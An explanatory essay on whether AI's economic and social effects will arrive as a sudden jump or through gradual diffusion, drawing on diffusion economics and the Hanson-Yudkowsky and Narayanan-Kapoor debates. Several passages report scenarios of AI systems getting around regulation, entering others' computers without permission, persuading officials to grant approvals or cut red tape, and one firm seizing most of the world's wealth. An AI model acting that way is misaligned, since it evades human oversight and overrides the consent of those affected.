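# Could AI's social and economic effects arrive as a sudden jump rather than by gradual diffusion?

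## What would it mean for AI's effects to arrive discontinuously?

Economists, computer scientists and researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how quickly AI will change society. Most economists expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, with effects that build up over years of adoption, reorganisation and regulatory approval. A smaller group expects the effects to stay modest for some time and then jump. Both sides describe change as "fast", "slow", "gradual" or "discontinuous", but they do not always mean the same things by these words.

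The dispute took its present shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson doubted that a small team could race ahead, because he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradual view and gave it a numerical test. In a point-by-point reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky (2021) argued, among other things, that regulation will keep AI's effects small until some system can get around it. Since 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that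 AI is a "normal technology". In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they deny that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability across the board, would have any immediate impact on the world.

### The technology, its abilities and its effects

A technology can advance smoothly while something that depends on it jumps, so it helps to distinguish between the technology itself (algorithms, chips, data), what a system built from it can do, and the resulting changes in the world.

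Gradual progress in a technology can produce an abrupt gain in ability. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, added little to earlier AI techniques and yet broke the trend in Go-playing strength. A new ability, in turn, may not cause an abrupt change in the outcomes it affects. Penicillin cures syphilis, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history by a small research group, found no abrupt break in American deaths from the disease when the drug arrived. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, he writes, and the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". Designing one in an hour would therefore hardly change when people get vaccinated.

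Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, imagines a case in which an AI improves at a steady rate but its effects jump. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he supposes that an AI's effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it the year it rises from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes the year it rises from 66 to 200. A chart of test scores, whether smooth or jagged, therefore does not settle whether AI's effects will jump.

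### Discontinuous and fast

A discontinuity is a change in some measured effect that is far larger than its earlier trend predicts for that period. AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of past progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and larger jumps "large".

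Whether a change counts as discontinuous depends on the curve used to extrapolate from earlier data. AI Impacts counts eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 if it extrapolates along straight lines or ordinary exponentials. But a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, fits the same data with no jumps of that size.

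A quantity can accelerate sharply and still stay on its trend. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, where each point on the face is barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerous to ski. He was describing a forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within a year after that. The forecast doesn't require a break in the curve of AI's abilities.

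The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Alexander, makes the same comparison. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people soon afterwards, one of the fastest forecasts in circulation. Yet it agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's part in AI research will grow gradually, and it states that "there are no discontinuities in our model". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly argues that each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the last, so the loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to people.

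The distinction still matters in practice. Continuous change passes through earlier stages, so someone watching the right measure could see it coming. But if the change is also fast, there may be little time to respond. A government could see plenty of warning signs during a three-year transformation and still have no law ready by the end of it.

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from modest to overwhelming. In a study for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Davidson's three years would be moderate on that scale, although Alexander says he and others used to call this kind of scenario "slow", a label Davidson considers a misnomer.

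### Which measure, and over what interval?

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of an abrupt technology, but whether they count as abrupt depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump in energy released per kilogram equalled about seven thousand years of earlier progress. The cost data show no similar jump. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 with the development programme included, while TNT itself cost roughly $10,500 per ton. These data are thin, and for conventional explosives they cover only the material, but they don't suggest that atomic bombs were cheaper. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares cost per death instead. It finds that the wartime atomic bombs were about level with firebombing, and that by 1950 atomic bombs were about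 ten times cheaper.

One explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and so find many small ones. Progress on those measures then looks smooth, while a measure nobody was trying to improve can jump suddenly.

Measures of AI's effects include output, employment, deaths and control over resources, and these need not change at the same pace. On employment, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expects AI to affect around 40 percent of jobs worldwide and speaks of "a slow moving tsunami", according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). She is forecasting very large effects without a jump. Control over resources, by contrast, could jump. In 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company, UberTool,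 that keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them only to invent better ones, until its costs are so low that it can burst out and dominate most industries. World output would show little sign of this beforehand, but the company's share of the world's wealth would rise suddenly once it expanded.

Whether a change looks like a jump depends on the time step as much as on the measure. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. He says there was an almost-critical reactor before the critical one, but only an hour before. Hourly readings would have shown a smooth approach, while annual readings would have shown a jump. He also cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were enormous in that day's news and in the politics that followed, with no story a tenth the size a year earlier, but hardly show in the total of American deaths for the decade.

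A change that looks gradual up close can also look like a jump over a longer period. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve. Output is continuous in that sense, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution still looks sudden.

A claim that AI's effects will be "discontinuous" is vague unless its author names the quantity and the interval, because nearly always some measure will look smooth and another abrupt. To guard against picking an obscure quantity, AI Impacts suggests checking for a jump in something broad that people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. A new ability that transformed the economy should cause a jump there too.

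### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output, the broadest economic measure. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects a slow takeoff because somewhat weaker but still very useful AI should come before any overwhelmingly powerful AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

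If output doubles in *n* years at a constant annual growth rate *g*, compounding gives (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (rate forecast for 2026) | 3.1% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The forecast in the top row is from the IMF, which in October 2026 projected world growth of 3.1 percent for the year, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, and 3.4 percent for 2027, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At 3.1 percent a year, the world economy would grow by 13 percent in four years. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires about six times that annual rate for four years.

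*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how abrupt such a takeoff could feel. Suppose AI can replace people in any work, so world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output. Over those four years AI alone nearly doubles the total, and ordinary human growth completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. With human output held level, annual growth across the five years is about 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent, and the first of those figures would not look unusual.

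If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the result would reverse. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only about an eighth of human output. With human output growing at 3 percent a year, the world economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the four years before that. In this simple model, the result of the test depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than roughly threefold a year.

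Kokotajlo looked for fast takeoffs in history using the same ratio, counting any doubling that came before a doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The figures for such remote periods are rough estimates, so neither case is strong evidence. The Industrial Revolution is not one of the cases he found.

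Yudkowsky would bet on the other side of the test if an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of output. But he mainly expects growth of about 5 percent a year until the day everyone dies, not an acceleration from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. A "fast" result could therefore mean either a boom that skipped a stage or extinction after years of ordinary growth. The test would also fail to detect mass unemployment, or one company's seizure of most of the world's wealth, if total output stayed near its trend.

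### What counts as permission?

Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth before the end depends partly on permission. A permission barrier is a law, licence, approval or owner's consent that somebody must satisfy or obtain before using a technology for some purpose. The term covers several kinds of rule:

- statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk uses;
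- licences, such as those that doctors and lawyers need in order to practise;
- a regulator's approval, such as the United States Food and Drug Administration's for medical devices, or a government's for self-driving cars;
- contracts and workplace rules, which may forbid staff to give a client's records to an outside AI service;
- the consent of the people who operate an AI system, and of the people or organisations it acts upon.

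Different people hold these permissions, and none of them can waive the need for another's. A regulator may approve an AI system for reading scans, for example, while a hospital's managers refuse it. An AI system that enters another company's computers without that company's agreement lacks permission even if its operator told it to do so. An AI system's action is therefore unauthorised unless the law, the people responsible for the system and the people responsible for its targets have all permitted it.

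People get around these barriers too. The AI Futures Project notes that millions of people use language models at work, often against company policy. In those cases a person breaks the rule and the AI does what the person asks, which differs from a system acting on its own. A system might also persuade an official to grant an approval. The barrier would then have failed to stop the system, even though the official formally gave permission.

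The need for permission is only part of what delays a technology. Even if licences were abolished, a firm might still leave AI unused because retraining its staff and rebuilding its procedures would cost more than the software saves.

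## Why do technologies usually spread gradually, and does AI fit the pattern?

Economists call the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries after its invention "diffusion". It usually takes years, even when the technology works well. Some people hear of the technology late, and it may be profitable for large users long before it is for small ones. Some users wait to see what others do, and firms may have to reorganise before they benefit. Economists and sociologists have modelled each of these causes of delay, and not all of the models predict gradual change.

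### Spread by contact

Hybrid corn, bred by crossing different strains, is the textbook case of gradual spread. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped curve called the logistic to the use of hybrid seed in each American state and crop district. The curve rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. Griliches described the spread in each place by the date it began (the origin), its speed (the slope) and the share at which it levelled off (the ceiling).

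If everyone eventually adopts, and *P* is the share of people who have adopted by time *t*, the logistic equation and its solution are:

d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(1 − *P*)

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *b* is the rate of spread and *t*₀ is the date when half have adopted, so ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*(*t* − *t*₀). The left side is −2.2 at 10 percent adoption and +2.2 at 90 percent, so the time between the two is about 4.4/*b*. At a rate of 0.5 a year, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 8.8 years. The earlier rise from 1 to 10 percent takes 4.8 years, during which few people would notice much change.

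A logistic curve can rise quickly. At a growth rate of 5 a year, it would go from 10 to 90 percent in ten and a half months, which would look like a jump in annual figures.

According to *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, by the economic historian Paul David (2003), Griliches used the logistic curve because it fitted the data, and gave no theoretical reason for it. Edwin Mansfield, who studied the spread of industrial equipment in the 1960s, supplied a reason. He supposed that users and non-users meet at random, and that non-users learn from users what the technology is good for. If *P* is the share of people who use the technology, the chance that a meeting is between a user and a non-user is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). Such meetings are rare when 1 percent of people are users, because there are few users to learn from. They are about 25 times as common at 50 percent,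 and rare again at 99 percent, because few non-users remain. Economists call this a contagion model because the same equation describes the spread of an infection.

Frank Bass, who studied sales of consumer durables, added people who adopt without hearing from a user, for example because of advertising. His equation, published in 1969, is d*P*/d*t* = (*p* + *qP*)(1 − *P*), where *p* measures this outside influence and *q* measures imitation. If *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38, non-users adopt at a rate of 3 percent a year at launch and 22 percent a year once half the population has adopted. New adoptions peak about six years after launch. If *q* were zero, there would be no S-curve, because new adoptions would be highest at launch and fall steadily from then on.

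Profit, as well as contact, affected how quickly farmers switched to hybrid corn. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) found that profit explained much of the difference between places. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but the same percentage gain produced more extra bushels on land that already yielded well. Farmers in Iowa therefore switched faster than farmers in Alabama. They were still cautious, and almost none planted all their corn land with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

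The seed also reached some places late because a hybrid that did well in one district could fail in another, so breeders had to develop new strains for each. Parts of Iowa had planted hybrids on a tenth of their corn acreage by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. In the dry west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because the seed did not pay on poorer land.

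### Users who switch at different times

David doubted that ignorance was the main cause of delay. In the 1960s he studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn harvesting machine that spread through the American Midwest before the Civil War. He assumed that farmers knew all about the reaper and wanted to cut their costs, and asked why so many still didn't use one.

David's answer was farm size. A reaper costs the same on a large farm as on a small one, but it saves more in wages where there is more grain to cut. Each farmer therefore has an adoption threshold, the point at which the machine becomes worth buying. David explains that the farmers with the most grain bought first. For the rest to follow, the reaper's cost had to fall relative to wages; hearing about the machine was not enough. The original 1834 design also needed an improvement, which its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, patented in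 1845.

As an invented example, suppose a reaper saves 60 cents in wages per acre and costs $48 a year to own. It then pays on farms of 80 acres or more. Of 100 farms, 10 have 80 acres, 20 have 70, 40 have 60, 20 have 50 and 10 have 40.

| Yearly cost of a reaper | Smallest farm on which it pays | Users among the 100 mixed farms | Users if all 100 farms had 60 acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 80 acres | 10 | 0 |
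| $42 | 70 acres | 30 | 0 |
| $36 | 60 acres | 70 | 100 |
| $30 | 50 acres | 90 | 100 |
| $24 | 40 acres | 100 | 100 |

Each farmer in this example goes from having no reaper one year to owning one the next. Total adoption rises along an S-curve because the farms differ in size. If they were all the same size, adoption would jump from zero to 100 percent.

Differences between regions have the same effect. David points out that a national adoption curve for hybrid corn would be far more drawn out than the curves for individual states, because the states started at different times. A national average can therefore hide quite sudden local changes.

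How gradually a technology spreads also depends on how quickly its cost falls. If a reaper's yearly cost dropped from $48 to $24 in one season, 90 of the 100 mixed farms would buy one immediately. Similarly, an AI system that suddenly became much cheaper or more capable could pass many users' thresholds for adoption at the same time.

Griliches later wrote that he had not been "entirely happy" with the formula for his curve, in which adoption simply rises with time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried an alternative in which better seed and falling prices drive adoption by making it more profitable.

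David shows that several models produce the same logistic curve, so an S-curve in the data isn't enough to determine which of these explanations is right. In one model, firms don't learn from each other. Those with the cheaper method earn more and reinvest it, so they grow faster than their rivals. If AI use follows an S-curve, we can't tell from that alone whether the remaining non-users need more information or a lower price.

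### Users who wait for one another

The farmers in David's model decide independently, but in other cases a person's decision depends on how many others have already acted. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled such cases in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. His main illustration was a riot, but he listed the adoption of innovations among the model's other uses.

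Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 have joined.

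If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The riot ends with one rioter, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by round *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

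The result is just as sensitive when thresholds follow a more ordinary distribution. Granovetter took a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25 and gradually widened it. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed about 12.2. A wider spread puts more people at low thresholds, and beyond that point there are enough of them for the chain reaction to reach the rest.

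Differences among people smoothed adoption in David's model because an outside condition, the cost of the machine, moves slowly past each farmer's threshold. Such differences can set off a cascade in Granovetter's model, where each person who joins changes the conditions for the next.

The jump in Granovetter's model is in the final outcome, which need not arrive quickly. In the example where everyone joins, only one person joins in each round, and a round could last a minute or a year. The full cascade is also fragile. Granovetter calculated the outcomes for random crowds of 100 people from a city with the same even spread of thresholds. In 37 percent of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so no one joins. In another 14 percent, one person starts and no one follows.

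He applied the idea to birth control in Korean villages, where some women waited until enough of their neighbours had adopted it. The same family-planning programme could succeed in one village and fail in another with nearly the same average preferences. Low use of AI is therefore weak evidence of strong reluctance, because hospitals waiting for a few others to go first would look, from the outside, much like hospitals that have decided against it.

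### The delay from reorganisation

A new technology often needs other changes before it becomes profitable. David notes that hybrid corn took up more nutrients, so farmers had to buy fertiliser and tanks to hold it. They might also need new wells, better weed control and enough credit to buy seed again after a bad harvest. A farmer who understood all this but could not afford it had good reason not to switch.

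David's best-known example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners would scrap a sound factory to do this, so much of the change came only when new factories were built. According to *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, an article from the design consultancy IDEO, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station.

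Part of that delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who make 100 units a year. It moves 10 staff off production to redesign its work around a new machine, and output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. The next year all 100 staff return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third that year, although the redesign raised output per worker by only a fifth. Across a whole economy, the dip and rebound are gentler because firms reorganise at different times.

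A technology can spread slowly through an economy even if some firms reorganise very quickly once they commit to it. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati gives the example of Henry Ford, who rebuilt his Highland Park plant around the moving assembly line in 1913–14. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months. Staff turnover reached 370 percent a year, and Ford more than doubled wages in response.

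### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI, arguing that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect effects as large as those of electricity, spread over decades.

They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own sources of delay. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on the essay, explains that later stages depend on earlier ones. The examples below come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

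| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation: useful products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
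| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

Success at one stage can be weak evidence of success at the next. Narayanan observes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering bar exam questions.

Developers also improve a technology by learning from its use in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because mistakes in a simulated game harm no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving and so produced more data. But this took over two decades, because a crash can kill someone and developers could expand testing only cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress on other consequential tasks that nobody can simulate well.

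Safety concerns slow adoption as well as development. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the AI Futures Project, describe about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways their developers did not foresee. For example, the medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

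Regulation enforces some of this caution, but a hospital also has good reason to avoid a tool that misses most patients with sepsis.

### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that they studied the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technical staff and training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into a chatbot. As evidence that professionals start using AI without waiting for their institutions, the reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

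David's model helps explain the difference. The hospital's tool has a high fixed cost, so it makes sense only for a large, committed buyer. A chatbot costs almost nothing to try and needs no installation, so the adoption threshold is low for nearly everyone. The AI Futures Project adds that a language model fits into existing work much as an assistant does. A lawyer already knows how to hand a task to a paralegal. Firms can therefore avoid some of the reorganisation that electric motors required, at least for tasks a person can hand over and check.

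The reply also challenges the example of self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The reply infers that current AI needs so much driving because it learns inefficiently from data, and argues that future systems need not have the same weakness. More efficient learning would shorten the time needed to learn a task, though developers would still have to convince the public that the result was safe.

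Most importantly, in their scenario for rapid change, adoption by AI companies, governments and the military matters most. AI companies are lightly regulated, skilled with the technology and quick to use their own newest models. If those models speed up AI research, average use among hospitals and law firms hardly affects how fast AI improves. They then expect very capable AI to help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

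In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new feature in a day, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day.

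A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. That is far below the 76 percent in the study that the AI Futures Project cites. The two surveys must have used different questions or different samples of doctors, so neither is a reliable guide to how much doctors rely on AI.

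ChatGPT's early growth is similarly ambiguous. It reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the early burst to curious people responding to the publicity. In Bass's terms, a strong outside influence brought in the first users, and their number is weak evidence of how quickly everyone else will change how they work.

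In their clarifications, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI differs from earlier technologies in one respect, which is that new features reach everyone at once. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save for a computer and wait for a better connection, and they learned gradually in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor think immediate access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and has made it feel much faster, because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest feature.

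The two sides still disagree sharply about self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of the delay. Better software will not by itself reform the institutions that run it. The AI Futures Project would answer that a sufficiently capable system could influence those institutions too. Adoption curves for corn or electricity can't settle this disagreement, because neither technology could act on the obstacles to its own use.

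Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They are developing tests to show when AI systems pass a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a small further gain could greatly change the effects. They regard passing such thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for large effects. If AI passed them and little changed in the following years, their view would gain support. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26.

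### Harm from a smooth but steep curve

Even if AI's effects arrive smoothly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they could still arrive fast enough to do lasting damage. Levy Yeyati models an economy in which AI eventually automates a fixed share of jobs, and examines the effect of reaching that share faster or slower.

Adoption in the model follows the logistic equation, so the number of workers who lose their jobs each year rises smoothly, peaks at the halfway point and then falls. If *A* is the share of jobs that AI eventually automates and *b* is the rate of adoption, the peak is *Ab*/4. When *A* is 20 percent, the peak is 2.5 percent of the workforce a year at an adoption rate of 0.5 and 5 percent at a rate of 1. The total is the same in both cases, but at the higher rate it arrives in half the time.

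Displaced workers join a queue for retraining. If *U* is the share of the population in the queue, it changes as follows:

d*U*/d*t* = newly displaced workers − (*ρ* + *μ*)*U*

Workers move from the queue into new jobs at the rate *ρ*, which depends on training centres, employment programmes and similar institutions. Others give up and leave the labour force for good at the rate *μ*. This second rate rises when workers are displaced faster than they can be retrained, because people expect a longer wait. It also rises as more retrained workers arrive and push down wages in the jobs that others are retraining for. Faster adoption therefore means higher peak unemployment and more people who never work again.

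In one set of illustrative figures, 91.5 percent of the working-age population ends up in jobs that AI has not automated if adoption is slow, but only 83.5 percent if it is fast. Wages in those jobs are lower under fast adoption for about 33 years, then higher because so many potential workers have given up. The higher final wages therefore don't show that fast adoption was better for workers.

These results come from a model with strong assumptions, and Levy Yeyati has not yet tested them against data. The basic version leaves out new kinds of work and the effect of higher output on wages. It also assumes that people who leave the labour force never return and that firms do not retrain their own staff. Levy Yeyati shows that new kinds of work would reduce the number who leave, and that the case for slowing adoption is weaker where such work appears quickly.

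In the model, firms choose how fast to adopt AI, and Levy Yeyati concludes that they would move faster than is best for society. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings, while everyone else in the queue faces a longer wait. Liability rules and industry standards could slow firms down. He also wants governments to expand retraining before displacement peaks, because an economy that can retrain people faster can safely adopt AI faster.

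## How much do laws and approvals hold back AI's effects?

Laws and approvals are only one cause of delay, but Yudkowsky's argument for a jump depends on them in particular, because an AI that ignored the law would still face many of the other causes. The argument therefore works only if legal delay is a large part of the total. An approval that takes a year doesn't necessarily add a year, because testing or construction might have taken that same year anyway.

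### Dourado's four sectors

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, asked whether AI might change everything except the economy. Computers, the internet and smartphones had transformed how he worked, yet American productivity had grown unusually slowly in the smartphone era. He argued that this was because these inventions did not address the main obstacles in the largest industries, four of which he examined.

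- Housing costs in big cities depend mostly on land-use policy, which is a matter of local politics. Dourado had also expected the internet to undercut estate agents, but they still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most homes.
- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a gas pipeline or a transmission line faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Software has improved drilling and the design of turbines, but it has not shortened this process.
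- In transport, the law had banned supersonic flight over the United States for 50 years, and the Biden administration opposed removing even one person from the crew of a cargo train.
- In health, it took a pandemic to bring in a modest telemedicine service. The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, according to the medical news site STAT.

By contrast, he was sure that AI would disrupt media, because nobody needs a permit to publish. But he estimated that media makes up perhaps 2 percent of the world economy.

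Some of these obstacles don't come from laws or required approvals. No law sets an estate agent's commission at 6 percent, and Dourado blames most of the rise in trial costs on "industry dysfunction". He also gives examples but doesn't estimate how much output the rules prevent. His essay is better evidence that institutions in general hold back large industries than that the law does.

### What a restricted sector does to the total

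If rules hold 70 percent of the economy at its present output and AI doubles the output of the other 30 percent, total output rises by 30 percent (0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3). In general, if a share *s* of output can benefit from AI and AI multiplies that part by *m*, total output is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1).

| Share of output free to benefit | Rise in total if that share doubles | Rise in total if it grows tenfold |
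|---|---|---|
| 2% (Dourado's figure for media) | 2% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 270% |
| 70% | 70% | 630% |

The effect on annual growth depends on how long the rise in output takes. A 30 percent rise spread over ten years adds about 2.7 percent a year. The same rise in a single year would be an unprecedented boom, but it would end after that year unless the sectors not held back by laws and approvals kept growing.

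The last column probably overstates the gain. People with ten times as many films to watch still need somewhere to live, and they will not pay ten times as much for films. The economist Matt Clancy made this point in *The Great Inflection*, a June 2023 debate with Besiroglu about AI and economic growth. He argued that if an industry's output grows much faster than demand for its products, the products become cheap and the industry shrinks as a share of the economy.

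His opponent, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, has helped quantify this effect. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider goods that people will accept only from other people. Their formula also applies to goods whose output the law fixes. If output stays fixed for a share *f* of goods and becomes unlimited for the rest, total output rises by a factor of *f*^(1/*ρ*). Here *ρ* is negative, and lies further below zero the harder it is to substitute one good for another.

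With 70 percent of the economy stuck and *ρ* at −2, unlimited output in the other 30 percent would multiply total output by only 1.2, and only once. With *ρ* at −0.4, close to the value that Erdil and Besiroglu find more realistic, the total would grow to about 2.4 times its original size. The gain is larger in both cases if workers can move into the restricted industries. Even so, tight rules over most of the economy could keep overall growth fairly ordinary while AI became extremely productive elsewhere.

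### Medicines

Researchers design a new medicine and test it on people in trials, and then a regulator reviews the results. AI can speed up the design stage without anyone's approval, and Yudkowsky's example of a vaccine designed in a day is the extreme case.

Suppose design takes three years, trials six and review one. If AI cut design to a day, the total would fall from ten years to about seven. Abolishing the review would save one more year. The trials would still take six years, and only some of that time is due to the law.

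Clancy points out that tests often have to wait for a natural process, such as the progress of a disease. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over five years takes about five years to test directly, whether or not a regulator requires the test. Doctors and insurers would want much of the same evidence even if the law did not require it.

Other trial delays do come from rules. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on technologies that societies have restricted, gives the example of human challenge trials, which regulation has almost eliminated. In these trials, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a disease. Without them, researchers must usually wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease naturally, which can take far longer when the disease is rare.

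Besiroglu expects AI to shorten the waiting as well. Researchers could run many experiments at once, design each to yield more information, and skip some because software had already predicted which compounds were toxic. Clancy replied that all of this is speculative.

If Besiroglu is right, the need for regulatory approval would account for a growing share of the delay. Researchers might learn what they needed within months but still be legally required to complete the longer trial. For today's medicines, though, an AI that could evade the regulator would save the review time and some of the trial time, but it would still take almost as long to find out whether the drug worked.

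### Driverless cars

Driverless cars make it easier to separate legal delays from technical ones, because some places changed the law before the technology was ready and others still have not changed it.

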